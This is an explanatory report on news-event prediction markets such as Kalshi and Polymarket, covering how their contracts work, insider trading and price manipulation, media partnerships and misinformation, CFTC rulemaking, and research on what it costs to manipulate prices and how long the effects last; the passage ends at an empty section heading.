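# Prediction markets on news events: manipulation, insider trading and the regulatory response

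## How event contracts work and how the markets grew

A prediction market is a venue where people trade event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The event can be an election result, a football score, a company announcement, a military strike or a particular word in a politician's speech. Two companies dominate the business. Kalshi runs a US exchange supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator. Polymarket runs an international exchange on a blockchain, which the CFTC does not supervise, and a separate regulated exchange for Americans.

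Event contracts are older than either company. In the 1990s, exchanges regulated by the CFTC listed contracts on insured property losses, bankruptcies and the weather, among other things, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). The CFTC recounts in a Federal Register notice (2026) that its staff also let the University of Iowa run an academic market in political contracts from the early 1990s, and that the agency registered its first prediction market in February 2004. The business stayed small until 2021.

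### One contract, from purchase to payment

If "yes" shares in a contract on whether a city's mayor will resign by June 30 cost 30 cents each, a trader can buy 1,000 of them for $300. If the mayor resigns in time, the shares pay $1,000, a gain of $700. Otherwise, they pay nothing and the trader loses the $300. Another trader holds the matching 1,000 "no" shares, bought at 70 cents each, and the two stakes together make up the $1,000 that goes to the winner, ignoring fees. Either trader can sell before the deadline. If a rumour lifts the "yes" price to 55 cents in May, the first trader can sell for $550 and keep a $250 profit whatever the mayor does afterwards.

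The price can be read as a forecast because buyers break even on average only when it matches the probability of the event. If the true chance of a resignation is *p*, the 1,000 shares pay 1,000 × *p* dollars on average, so $300 is a fair price only when *p* is 0.3. Someone who puts the chance at 40% expects to make $100 by buying them, and someone who puts it at 20% expects to make the same amount by buying 1,000 "no" shares at 70 cents. Their trades push the price towards the point where demand for "yes" and "no" balances. The price is only an approximate forecast, since fees, money locked up until June and rich traders with poor judgement can all pull it away from the best available estimate.

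On average, a share's price is a good approximation of its chance of winning. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) compared the prices of some 238 million trades on Polymarket with the outcomes. Shares that traded between 20 and 30 cents cost 25.3 cents on average and won 25.0% of the time. Shares between 80 and 90 cents cost 85.2 cents on average and won 86.2% of the time, the largest gap anywhere in the price range. But these averages come from an archive in which sport and crypto markets far outnumber political ones, so they are weak evidence that the price of a single thinly traded contract on a secret operation is accurate.

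Traders buy from each other, not from the exchange, so even a small order can move the price when few shares are on offer. Traders post offers to buy or sell at chosen prices, and the list of standing offers is called the order book. Suppose the book for the mayor contract holds only 200 "yes" shares for sale at 30 cents, 300 at 32 and 500 at 36. A trader who wants 1,000 at once takes all three offers, spends $336 and leaves the last traded price at 36 cents. Anyone who reads the price as a probability now sees a six-point jump. With 100,000 shares on offer at 30 cents, the same purchase would not have moved the price at all. The supply of standing offers depends on a small group. In Qin and Yang's archive, 1% of the wallets that post standing offers account for 84% of the volume on that side of the trades.

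Settlement is the decision on whether the event happened and the payment that follows. The contract's rules name a settlement source, such as an official report, a map, a price feed or a thermometer reading. On a conventional exchange, the operator checks the source and pays out. A blockchain has no built-in access to outside information, so Polymarket's international exchange uses an oracle, a procedure for entering the outcome into the system. Holders of a crypto token have voted on disputed outcomes there. On both kinds of exchange, payment depends on the source and the wording of the rules, which usually match what happened but may not.

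### Two exchanges and two kinds of record

Kalshi is a designated contract market, an exchange registered with the CFTC that may offer derivatives to the general public. Such an exchange doesn't need permission for each new contract, but it must certify in writing that the contract complies with the law, and the CFTC must receive the certification at least one business day before trading starts. In return, according to the Federal Register notice, the exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and it must monitor its market for false prices and interference with settlement. A special rule also gives the CFTC something like a veto over contracts about war, crime, gaming and similar activities. On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved new regulations for applying that rule, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving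 Enumerated Activities* (2026). Many states regard much of what Kalshi offers as unlicensed gambling.

Polymarket began outside this system. Its international exchange matches buyers and sellers on its own servers and settles each trade on Polygon, a public blockchain, in a crypto token whose value tracks the dollar. In January 2022 the CFTC fined the company $1.4 million for offering contracts to Americans without registering, and Polymarket closed the exchange to US users. To return to the US, it paid $112 million in July 2025 for QCEX, a little-known exchange that already held a CFTC designation, and the purchase led to Polymarket US. That autumn Front Office Sports described the company as preparing to re-enter the country after more than three years.

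At first, the new exchange was much smaller than the international one, with $1.3 billion in trading in April 2026 compared with $9 billion, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months*. By October its volume had reached about $14.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026), which used a different tracking service. The international exchange still operates, and Americans can reach it with a VPN, software that disguises a user's location. Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings*, noted a report that the CFTC had reopened an investigation into that access.

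For studying misconduct, the important difference between the companies is which data they make public. Every trade on Polymarket's international exchange produces a permanent public record of the time, price, size and two wallets involved. A wallet is a pseudonymous blockchain account, so anyone can see its trades but not its owner's name. Qin and Yang built their archive of 1.2 billion trade records, from November 2022 to April 2026, from these entries. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) followed 11,989 wallets for six weeks using the company's public data feed. The same analysis was not possible for Kalshi, which does not release this kind of user data. Kalshi does check who its customers are, so its staff can identify a suspicious trader far more easily than a blockchain analyst can. Outsiders mostly have to wait for Kalshi, a regulator or a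 court to publish information.

The blockchain record also has gaps. It leaves out offers that nobody accepts, so the archive doesn't show when a trader posts large orders and then withdraws them. One person can also run several wallets. The raw totals are misleading because about 53% of the trades in Qin and Yang's archive were by-products of the platform's own routing. Excluding them reduces the recorded volume from $60.9 billion to $28.6 billion.

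All this skews what the public knows. Independent evidence of suspicious trading comes overwhelmingly from Polymarket, but the shortage of such evidence about Kalshi is weak evidence that its traders behave better. The regulator's view should improve somewhat. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a rule that requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027.

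### Insider trading and manipulation

Insider trading means trading on material nonpublic information in breach of a duty to keep it confidential or not to use it for gain. Information is material if it would move the price once it became public. An aide who has seen the mayor's resignation letter and buys "yes" shares is insider trading, because the job forbids using that secret for gain. A reporter who notices removal vans outside the mayor's house and buys the same shares also knows more than the market, but has broken no duty. Both are engaged in informed trading, a wider category that includes lawful and unlawful trades.

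Derivatives markets have always tolerated a good deal of informed trading. An airline that uses derivatives to fix its fuel costs knows its own plans better than its counterparties do, and this is accepted. An advantage that looks unfair is therefore not enough to show that a trade was illegal, and neither is a wallet's history. A new account that places one large, well-timed bet looks informed, and the blockchain records the bet to the second, but proving insider trading requires identifying the owner and establishing what duty the owner owed, and to whom.

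Manipulation is a different kind of misconduct. It means trading, or interfering with an event or the source used to settle the contract, to produce a false price or outcome. It takes three forms, and the mayor contract can illustrate each.

- **Moving the price.** A trader buys "yes" shares heavily in a thin order book so that the market shows a 60% chance of resignation. This needs only money. It pays if the trader can sell to latecomers before the price falls back, or if the point was to get the 60% into the news.
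- **Changing the event.** The mayor, or someone with a hold over the mayor, buys "yes" shares and then brings the resignation about. Only people close to the event can do this. The contract settles correctly, which makes the scheme hard to see from the outcome alone.
- **Changing the record of the event.** The rules name the city's website as the settlement source, and someone gets a false notice posted there. The mayor is still in office, and the "yes" shares pay anyway.

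Manipulating an outcome can overlap with insider trading. A mayor who buys shares that pay out if she resigns, and then resigns, has traded on a secret and also produced the outcome. The Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC enforces, seems to have been written on the assumption that this will not happen, since it describes the events that can underlie such contracts as "beyond the control of the parties". That assumption is safe for the temperature in Chicago, but a particular person decides the outcome of a speech, a product launch or a raid, and nothing in the mechanics of the contract stops that person from trading.

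### Growth, and the small share that is news

Exchanges regulated by the CFTC listed about five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020. They listed 131 in 2021, stayed near that level for several years, and listed about 1,600 in 2025. The number of contract types open to traders, a different measure, rose from more than 220 in 2021 to more than 8,000 in May 2026, according to *Sports, Speculation, and the Public Interest*, by two Mayer Brown lawyers (Juarez and Pinedo, 2026).

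Trading volume then grew. Most published monthly figures come from The Block, a firm that tracks digital assets. *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026), a Pew analysis, uses The Block's data. The Block's own report, *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume falls 15% in August* (2026), extends the series by a month.

| Month | Combined volume, Kalshi and Polymarket | Source |
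|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | $0.8 billion | Radde |
| November 2024 (US presidential election) | $4.7 billion | Radde |
| May 2025 | $1.9 billion | Radde |
| April 2026 | about $24 billion | Pew Research Center |
| July 2026 (end of the football World Cup) | $53 billion | Radde |
| August 2026 | $45.3 billion | The Block |

Juarez and Pinedo put trading volume in March 2026 at over $25 billion. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) gives the latest figure, $123.6 billion in October 2026. That figure comes from the crypto arm of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that has invested in Kalshi, and is not from the same data series as the table.

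"Volume" here is notional, which means that each contract counts as the $1 it might pay rather than what the buyer spent. The trader who put $300 into the mayor contract added $1,000 to the total. In October traders paid $22.7 billion in cash for $123.6 billion of contracts, or about 18 cents per contract. Notional volume rose 58% from September while cash rose 25%, so much of the increase in notional volume came from a shift towards cheaper, longer-odds contracts. Parlays, which pay only if several outcomes all come true, are a likely cause. By Gouker's figures, they made up about $68 billion of Kalshi's roughly $142 billion in volume in the third quarter. Both measures show growth, but the cash figure better reflects how much money people are putting at risk.

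Most trading is on sport, which reportedly accounts for more than 85% of trading on Kalshi, according to the Congressional Research Service. Pew's count covers a longer period, starting in July 2024, before Kalshi offered sport, and puts sport at 80% and politics at 4%. On Polymarket's international exchange, sport made up 39% of trading over the same period, politics (including geopolitics) 32% and cryptocurrency 20%. On Sunday, September 13, 2026, National Football League contracts alone made up 59% of all prediction market volume, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume* (2026).

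*How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports that the 2026 US elections drew $2.7 billion in notional volume across Kalshi and Polymarket. A single Polymarket question, on who would win the World Cup, drew more, at around $4 billion, according to The Block's *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume reaches all-time high in July*.

News contracts are therefore a minority of the trading, and a very small one on Kalshi, but they account for most of the well-known insider cases, which concern a military raid, air strikes, a company's internal data and unpublished polls. There appears to be no published count of cases by type of contract. Sport has insiders too, such as a team doctor who knows about an injury, but the injury only shifts the odds of a match that hasn't been played yet. An officer who has read the order for a raid, or an employee who has seen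 next week's announcement, may already know the outcome while the contract still trades at 10 cents.

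## How the platforms reach users through the news

News contracts are a small part of the trading, but Kalshi and Polymarket have both put much effort into reaching people through the news. When a story breaks, an exchange lists a contract on what might happen next. Kalshi takes about one business day to do this, and Polymarket's international exchange can do it within hours. The company then posts the headline on social media, or a broadcaster shows the price on air, and anyone who thinks the price is wrong can open an app and trade.

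Hanna Horvath, who writes a newsletter about money, complained that people can now bet on Iran's next missile targets in the same app as a basketball game or the Best Picture award. Her remark appears in *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review survey of the industry's media deals.

On January 15, 2026, a false post by one of the two companies may have raised the price of a bet that President Trump would buy at least part of Greenland before 2027. At 3 p.m. the price implied a 22.7% chance, according to InGame. At 4:26 p.m. the company published a "JUST IN" post on X that made a sale look close. The US and Denmark had actually set up a group to discuss security, and X attached a note calling the post false. The implied chance was 27.9% by 6 p.m. and later peaked at 33%. Ignoring fees, a trader who bought at 3 p.m. and sold at the peak would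 have made about 45%, whether or not Trump ever buys any of Greenland. The timing suggests that the post contributed to the rise, but the new group was also news, and a single before-and-after comparison can't separate the two effects.

### Kalshi's agreement with CNN

Kalshi's first major news partnership was with CNN, and Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025) first reported the deal on December 2, 2025. CNN gets a live feed of Kalshi's prices on politics, news, culture and weather, which its journalists can use on television, online and on social media. Harry Enten, the network's chief data analyst, leads the work. Kalshi gets exposure on a major news channel, and the deal bars CNN from using any other prediction market's data.

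It is less clear who pays. Tarek Mansour, Kalshi's chief executive, told Axios that CNN pays nothing to license the data. *CNN Begins Showing Gambling Odds On News Under Kalshi Partnership*, an article on a site that campaigns against gambling harm, says The New Yorker reported that Kalshi is paying CNN. The article found no sign that CNN earns a commission when viewers sign up. The direction of payment matters because a newsroom that buys data has presumably judged it worth the price, as with a poll, while one that takes money to show data is closer to selling airtime.

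Kalshi's prices appear on screen in a ticker during segments that feature its data, and in Enten's analysis. CNN featured Kalshi in a segment called "The Odds" at least 115 times between December and early July, or three to four times a week, according to a count quoted in a hostile blog post, Pharyngula's *Kalshi is not evidence* (2026). According to the same passage, Enten often suggests on air that Kalshi's predictions are more accurate than others.

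Kalshi makes a similar claim in its announcement of the deal, boasting that it "called" the 2025 New York mayoral election eight minutes after the polls closed and hours before the media. The comparison is poor. A contract can trade at 98 cents while some doubt remains, and traders bear the loss if the price is wrong. A broadcaster that projects a winner tells its audience the race is over, so it has good reason to wait longer.

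Neither Kalshi's announcement nor the Axios report includes a rule on whether CNN's staff may trade. CNN may restrict this internally, and it has reason to, because Kalshi offers contracts, called "mention markets", on whether someone will say a particular word on CNN's own programmes. A producer who has seen the script knows more than other traders, and a presenter can decide the outcome by saying the word. Journalists also influence contracts unrelated to their own programmes, because press reports can decide how a contract settles. Traders have threatened at least one reporter over a story.

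### Other newsrooms

Days after the CNN announcement, Kalshi signed a multi-year partnership with the business channel CNBC, according to Card Player. Polymarket had already begun supplying Yahoo Finance in November 2025 and later reached an agreement with Dow Jones, publisher of The Wall Street Journal. Time and Sports Illustrated made data deals with another company, Galactic. In April 2026, CJR wrote that Kalshi was reportedly in advanced talks with Fox Corp. Value The Markets' *Kalshi and Fox Corp. Transform Prediction Markets in Mainstream Media* treats that partnership as settled and describes Kalshi's forecasts as appearing on Fox's broadcasts and digital services.

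Viewers of CNN and Fox may be less used to market prices than readers of Yahoo Finance and The Wall Street Journal, who probably know that a price can be wrong. On television, a number also disappears before anyone can check how much money has been bet. The terms of these deals are hard to compare because, CJR found, who pays whom, how much and for what remained largely undisclosed. Neither Kalshi nor Polymarket answered CJR's questions.

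### Information or advertising

Mansour's case for the partnerships is that newsrooms have traditionally explained what has happened or is happening, and that market prices can help their audiences judge what may happen next. Polymarket says that "journalism is better when it's backed by live markets." Michael Selig, the CFTC's chairman, has said that prediction markets can "serve as an important check on our news media". These claims have some merit. Qin and Yang's archive showed that Polymarket's prices are close to the true odds on average. A viewer who hears a pundit predict a government shutdown is better informed if they also learn that people with money at stake put the chance at 20%.

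Critics see the deals as a more respectable form of gambling sponsorship. Danny Funt, who wrote a book on American sports gambling, compared them to ESPN's partnership with DraftKings and the Associated Press's with FanDuel, which some people in journalism viewed as a "necessary evil" for companies fighting to survive. Nik Usher, who teaches communication at the University of San Diego, thinks the new deals go further, because casinos and sports betting companies never claimed that their odds could substitute for opinion polls. G. Elliott Morris, an election forecaster who used to run FiveThirtyEight, warns in CJR's *A Bet Is Not a Poll* (2026) that it is dangerous to claim to predict the future during an election campaign.

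CJR's survey suggests that the platforms also have a regulatory motive. Kalshi and Polymarket want federal law to treat them as financial exchanges, and that position is easier to defend if the public associates them with politics and economics instead of football. The CNN agreement fits this explanation well, because it appears to focus on politics, news, culture and weather, although most of Kalshi's trading is on sport. If Kalshi had wanted only to sell more of its main product, it would probably have started with sport.

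Some other objections in the survey are weaker. Traders don't represent the public, but a forecast, unlike a poll, doesn't need a representative sample. A market can also offer real insight even if no trader holds nonpublic information, because people can do better than a pundit by weighing public information carefully. The risk of manipulation is more serious, especially when a broadcaster quotes a contract that few people trade.

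A market price shown on the news can both inform viewers and advertise the exchange. Value The Markets reports that roughly 70% of Kalshi's users come mainly for forecasts, a figure that presumably comes from the company. If that is right, most of Kalshi's audience already treats it as a source of news, and most of those people could still become regular traders. How CNN presents the price therefore matters. A heavily traded election price is useful reporting when it appears beside the polls, with the trading volume and any payment disclosed. CNN's exclusivity clause makes such reporting harder because Enten can't show viewers when Polymarket's price differs.

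### Breaking news from the exchanges

Kalshi and Polymarket also post news from their own accounts, in the urgent style of a wire service. Axios' *Prediction markets have a fake news problem* (2026) observed that few of the rules and norms of journalism apply to these accounts, although their posts can spread faster and further than verified reporting. In March 2026 Polymarket took its association with breaking news offline by putting its name to a Washington bar called the Situation Room, after the White House's crisis centre.

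Some of the false posts distort a real event. Polymarket claimed that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, had given young people advice that named two companies. According to BeInCrypto, Bezos had spoken almost three months earlier and had mentioned neither company, recommending only that they work first at "a best practices company somewhere". Bezos replied, "Not sure why Polymarket made this up," Status reported. In another post, since deleted, Polymarket said that Trump had deported so many people from Minnesota that the state was projected to lose a seat in Congress.

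In March 2026 The New York Times reviewed Polymarket's accounts, which have millions of followers between them, and identified hundreds of posts with false or misleading information, according to Popular Information's *The “truth machine” is lying to you*. That count doesn't give an error rate without the total number of posts. Popular Information also describes a post about the Los Angeles mayoral primary that carried real Polymarket odds, but for winning the whole election rather than the primary.

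Polymarket's own market pages have a related problem with errors in the AI-written notes that explain price moves. A trader may well read one of these notes just before buying. The Tow Center, a journalism research institute at Columbia University, downloaded more than 65,000 entries from the timelines of 152 markets with at least $1 million at stake. CJR reported that one entry described Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announcing a run for president, which she has never done, and cited an Associated Press page that doesn't exist. Six weeks later, another entry attributed a 40% drop in her price to a fundraising shortfall and also cited a dead link. The researchers found more than a dozen faulty citations in the 2028 presidential market alone. That is few compared with 65,000 entries, but this is one of the markets where a false report about a candidate matters most.

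### Affiliates and paid influencers

Other people post on the companies' behalf. X lets an organisation attach its badge to affiliated accounts. CJR's *Polymarket Affiliates Are Spreading Misinformation on X* (2026) describes "news" accounts with ties to betting markets that meet a demand for breaking news on X, which many journalists have left. Many affiliates cover sport. Front Office Sports reported that Emma Vance, who had a Polymarket Sports badge and called herself "lead Polymarket reporter", went viral with a false story that the basketball star Giannis Antetokounmpo had asked for a trade. *Kalshi, Polymarket are partnering with X accounts claiming to be sports insiders* describes affiliates that had been labelled as parodies or had repeatedly posted false information.

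Kalshi has cut ties with at least one affiliate, @InsiderWire, after the account, which carried a Kalshi badge, endorsed another user's call to "deport all Indians". Kalshi said it had "zero tolerance for this behavior".

In the most serious episode, influencers under contract with Kalshi and Polymarket spread false claims of election fraud after California's June 2026 elections and cited the markets' odds as evidence, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Padilla (2026). Candidates trading at 80 cents should lose about one time in five, so such a loss is not in itself evidence of fraud, though it may lead a reader to suspect that someone stole the election. The posts carried the label "paid partnership". According to the letter, millions of people saw them, and they came down only after the press reported on them.

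Polymarket told WIRED that its affiliate guidelines prohibit false and misleading statements and that it was pursuing more accounts that had broken its policies, but it declined to share the wording of its contracts. Other similar posts were still online when WIRED published *Polymarket and Kalshi Say Influencer Partners Can’t Deny Election Results, Actually* (2026). The article also cites a Politico report that Polymarket's chief marketing officer, Matthew Modabber, pays creators directly through PayPal. In their August letter, the senators called on the companies to end their contracts with anyone who undermines free and fair elections, and complained that some of the same influencers were still posting misinformation.

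### The CFTC's marketing proposal

The structure of these exchanges helps explain why promotion has been loosely supervised. In traditional derivatives trading, a broker stands between the customer and the clearinghouse, which holds traders' money and pays the winners. The broker has duties to the customer, including a duty to avoid abusive sales and marketing. Many small traders now deal directly with a clearinghouse. Staff at the CFTC (2025) pointed out in a December 2025 request for comment that this leaves some of a broker's usual responsibilities uncovered. Caroline Pham, then the agency's acting chairman, raised the same concern in a statement carried by Mondo Visione.

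On December 3, 2026, the CFTC proposed rules to fill the gap by setting marketing standards for exchanges and clearinghouses and limiting the incentives they can offer (CoinLab, *CFTC proposes new retail investor protections rule*, 2026). The agency's press release doesn't name prediction markets, but the 226-page proposal is plainly aimed at them. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) lists restrictions on undisclosed influencer promotion, "risk-free" bonuses, credit-card funding and odds displayed in a bookmaker's style. In the US, that style shows a 30-cent contract as +233, meaning that a winning $100 bet earns a profit of $233.

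The important change for paid promoters is that an exchange would be liable for marketing by third parties (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Proposes Marketing and Incentive Rules for Exchanges*). At present a company can drop an influencer after a bad post and point to its guidelines. Under the proposal, it would have a strong reason to check posts before they went out. Disclosure rules alone would have done little about the California posts, which already carried a label. Liability could cover them if the CFTC counts a false election claim with odds attached as marketing. That seems likely for a paid post, but it is less clear for a "BREAKING" item that mentions no contract, or for prices on CNN, where the network's journalists choose what to show.

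The proposal would also add a step between reading a headline and betting on it. According to Cryptured's *CFTC proposes rules for direct retail derivatives clearing* (2026), small traders could still hold positions directly at the clearinghouse but would have to trade through a registered broker, who would sign them up and give them a risk disclosure before their first position. The clearinghouse would have to hold enough money to cover the largest possible loss on each position and couldn't lend to these traders.

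The proposed rules are not yet in force. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, which means February 2027 at the earliest, and the CFTC may then change the text. Selig has said the rules should protect customers without imposing unnecessary costs on the exchanges. They would apply to Polymarket US but not to the company's international exchange. An influencer who tells followers to look at the odds on Polymarket is advertising both, and the company could argue that a given post promoted only the international one.

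## Moving a price that the news quotes

Newsrooms now quote market prices much as they quote polls, and anyone with money can move a price. Someone who wants a candidate to look stronger could try to push up the price of that candidate's contract and wait for the press to report it as the chance of winning. This works only if the inflated price lasts until a journalist sees it and the journalist thinks the contract is worth quoting.

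### What a ten-point push costs

Suppose a contract on whether a senator will lose her seat trades at 40 cents and few people are selling. In the order book, 1,000 "yes" shares are for sale at 41 cents, 2,000 at 43, 3,000 at 46 and 4,000 at 50. A buyer who takes all 10,000 pays $4,650, an average of 46.5 cents each, and moves the last traded price to 50 cents. A reporter who checks at that moment could write that the market gives the senator an even chance of losing.

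The buyer can recover most of the $4,650. If nothing about the race has changed, other traders will sell until the price is back at 40 cents, and the buyer can then get at most $4,000 for the shares, a loss of $650 or 14%. The loss is larger if bids are as scarce as offers were. Holding the shares until the election also loses $650 on average, since 10,000 shares with a 40% chance of paying $1 are worth $4,000, but the buyer ends up either $5,350 ahead or $4,650 behind.

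Holding the price at 50 cents is harder. Anyone who still thinks the probability is 40% will sell at 50 cents, and the manipulator has to buy whatever they offer. If they sell 100,000 shares in a day, the manipulator needs another $50,000 and loses $10,000 of it on average. The cost depends mostly on how many people disagree with the price and how much money they have. This manipulator expects to lose money on the contract and hopes to benefit elsewhere, unlike someone who moves the price of Bitcoin to make a Bitcoin contract pay out.

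### Which price moves reach the press

*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) measures how often the press quotes a contract after its price has jumped. It joins 173.7 million Polymarket trades from 2024 and 2025 to 6,990 English-language articles that mention prediction markets.

Matching each sentence to the contract it referred to was the hard part. A text search found 1,826 sentences that seemed to pair a market with a probability. For each one, software ranked the possible contracts by shared words, names, dates and the direction of the quoted odds. The researchers then used a language model to determine whether the sentence quoted market odds and whether the top-ranked contract was the right one. This left 1,582 quotations, and the researchers matched 918 of them to a specific contract. Two people who couldn't see the model's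 answers checked 303 sentences that it had accepted. By the first checker's count, the model was correct on 98.7% of the quotations and 97.6% of the contracts. Because they checked only accepted sentences, these results give little indication of how many quotations the software missed. Only 13 of the 918 concerned Kalshi, so the analysis covers Polymarket alone.

Ibrahim and Zaki call a price jump a "dislocation" if it is at least five percentage points and the net buying or selling that accompanies it ranks in the top tenth for that contract over the previous 30 days. They excluded the last 48 hours before settlement, when prices move toward 0 or 100 anyway, and found 44,976 dislocations. The definition includes honest trading on real news as well as manipulation.

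Among the articles that the software had shortlisted as possibly about a contract, the share that quoted its odds was about 33% higher after a dislocation than in the same contract's ordinary weeks. When the researchers shuffled the dislocation labels 1,000 times within the same topic and week, they almost never got a gap that large. The pattern held in both years for sport, politics, finance and crypto, but not for culture, weather or technology. The pattern doesn't show that the price moves caused the coverage, because a debate or a court ruling can move a price and prompt news coverage on the same day.

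Reporters mostly quote contracts that are already well known, and the size of a price jump mattered less than the researchers had expected. A jump one standard deviation larger than average was associated with about 17% higher odds of a quotation within three days. One standard deviation more trading in the contract, measured on a logarithmic scale, was associated with about 84% higher odds.

Old order books aren't public, so Ibrahim and Zaki estimated the cost of a move from completed trades. For each contract they fitted a straight line,

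Δp = α + λq,

where q is the net dollars spent on buying in a given interval and Δp is the change in price. If λ is the rise per dollar, a five-point move takes 0.05/λ dollars. The median was $21,773 for five points and $43,547 for ten, which is double only because the line is straight. The senator's contract, at $4,650 for ten points, is therefore a very thin one. Dividing the cost of a five-point move by the share of dislocations that the press quoted within seven days gives what the researchers call "epistemic leverage".

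| Contracts ranked by earlier trading | Median cost of a five-point move | Quoted within seven days | Cost divided by quotation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $5,171 | 0.55% | $933,000 |
| Second | $7,824 | 1.02% | $770,000 |
| Middle | $16,573 | 1.66% | $997,000 |
| Fourth | $25,947 | 3.88% | $669,000 |
| Highest fifth | $56,927 | 6.93% | $822,000 |

In the top row, a manipulator would need to push prices about 180 times on average to get one quoted, compared with about 14 times in the bottom row. The total cost is similar because the news rarely quotes the contracts that are cheap to move. It varies much more by topic, from $293,000 for culture and $455,000 for politics to $5.58 million for sport. Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that the exposed contracts are the few prominent ones, and that a campaign or a government could easily afford to move them.

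These sums are rough, and they err in both directions. They overstate the cost of manipulation because they count all the money traded, and a manipulator gets most of it back. At the 14% loss in the worked example, $822,000 of trading would cost about $115,000. But the quotation rates include jumps with real news behind them, which reporters had another reason to cover, so a manipulated price would probably be quoted less often. The cost estimates also rest on the 43% of cases in which the researchers could detect any effect of buying on price, and they exclude contracts with more than 50,000 trades. That presumably leaves out the 2024 presidential contract, which is the sort that newspapers quote.

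Of the dislocations that the press quoted, 58% were first quoted more than a day later. A false price that disappeared within an hour would be gone before most of those articles appeared. It could still appear on a live television ticker such as CNN's, but CNN's partnership with Kalshi began only in December 2025, the last month of the data.

### How long a push lasts

In the older political markets, prices recovered quickly after a trader pushed them. On October 15, 2004, one trader's sales on TradeSports, an online exchange based in Dublin, drove the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in about three minutes. In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) obtained the trading records and found that the effect was no longer statistically detectable five minutes after the selling began. A 13-point drop a month earlier took about 45 minutes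 to fade.

The October trader put in about $20,000 and would have lost more than a tenth of it by immediately buying the contracts back. The Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000, covered the episode. This was cheap publicity, though not necessarily the kind a manipulator would want. TradeSports had issued a press release attributing the price fall to a single investor, and the Journal and Time repeated this explanation, so their readers learned more about suspicious trading than about any trouble for Bush.

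Outsiders could not be sure why that trader sold. To avoid that kind of doubt, one of the two economists had made 11 planned trades on the University of Iowa's market during the 2000 presidential campaign. He used a digit of the Dow Jones index to choose which party to back, so the trades carried no information. They totaled $3,116, about 2% of all trading in that market. A typical $240 purchase of the contract on who would win the popular vote left the price about 2.5 cents higher half an hour later. On average, half of the effect disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve. The effect took about a day to fade when he traded late in the campaign or in two related contracts at once. Trades in two related contracts look more like the work of someone with real news.

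Rhode and Strumpf also studied newspaper reports of New York election betting from 1880 to 1944, in which party operatives openly took part. They found 46 accusations of manipulation, sham bets or bluffing. In presidential races, the Democratic price jumped about 12 points at the time of alleged manipulation by Democrats, and most of that jump was gone two days later. When they added state and city races, the Democratic price was still somewhat high after five days. This is weaker evidence than the Iowa trades because the accusations may have been false, or real news may have moved the odds.

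A 2006 laboratory experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter similarly found that traders with a motive to distort the price could not make it a worse predictor, according to Rhode and Strumpf. But laboratory markets typically involve students trading on simple clues about something abstract, such as the number of balls in an urn, and each study includes so few markets that small effects are hard to detect.

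Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a far larger test, with less reassuring results. They used Manifold, a site where people traded a play currency they could convert into charitable donations. They randomly assigned 817 live markets to have the price pushed up five points, pushed down five points or left alone. No push cost more than the equivalent of $2. The gap between the raised and lowered markets began at ten points and shrank to about 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6, still more than half the original gap, after 60. In a follow-up with a currency redeemable for dollars, they pushed 110 markets by four points for an average of $15.72 each. Prices seemed to recover faster, but the gap was still visible six days later, when the full data ended.

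Their explanation is that traders learn from prices. In their model, a trader who privately puts the chance at π and sees a price of p moves to a new belief of

λp + (1 − λ)π,

where λ measures how much the trader trusts the market. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in the cost estimate.) With λ at 0.5, someone who thought the senator had a 40% chance of losing and then sees 50 cents now believes 45%. The contract looks overpriced by five cents instead of ten, so this trader bets less against it. If λ is 1, the false price never corrects. Even when λ is 0, only about 40% of the push disappeared in their basic simulation, because the traders were cautious and had limited money.

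The model implies that markets with more traders should recover better, and they did. After a week, markets with an above-median number of traders had recovered 33% of the push, compared with 17% for the rest. An outside estimate also gives traders a reason to doubt the market price. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, recovered 47%, compared with 23% for those whose question did not, although this difference is statistically weaker.

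The two sets of results may differ because the markets and the price moves were of such different sizes. The average Manifold market had 27 traders when its price was pushed, and journalists hardly ever quote contracts that obscure. TradeSports had handled more than $15 million in trading on the 2004 election. A 44-point crash with no news behind it is also much less believable than a five-point drift. It seems likely that false prices last longest in contracts with no audience, and that those in prominent contracts mostly fade before a newspaper prints them.

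Nobody has tested this by moving prices at random in a very large market. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that price changes made this way might last longer there, because reversing them takes more money than cautious traders will risk and because an expensive bet looks well informed. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) adds some support with a computer simulation in which the distortion depends on how rich the large trader is relative to everyone else, how firmly the others hold their views and how much they follow the herd.

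### The French trader in 2024

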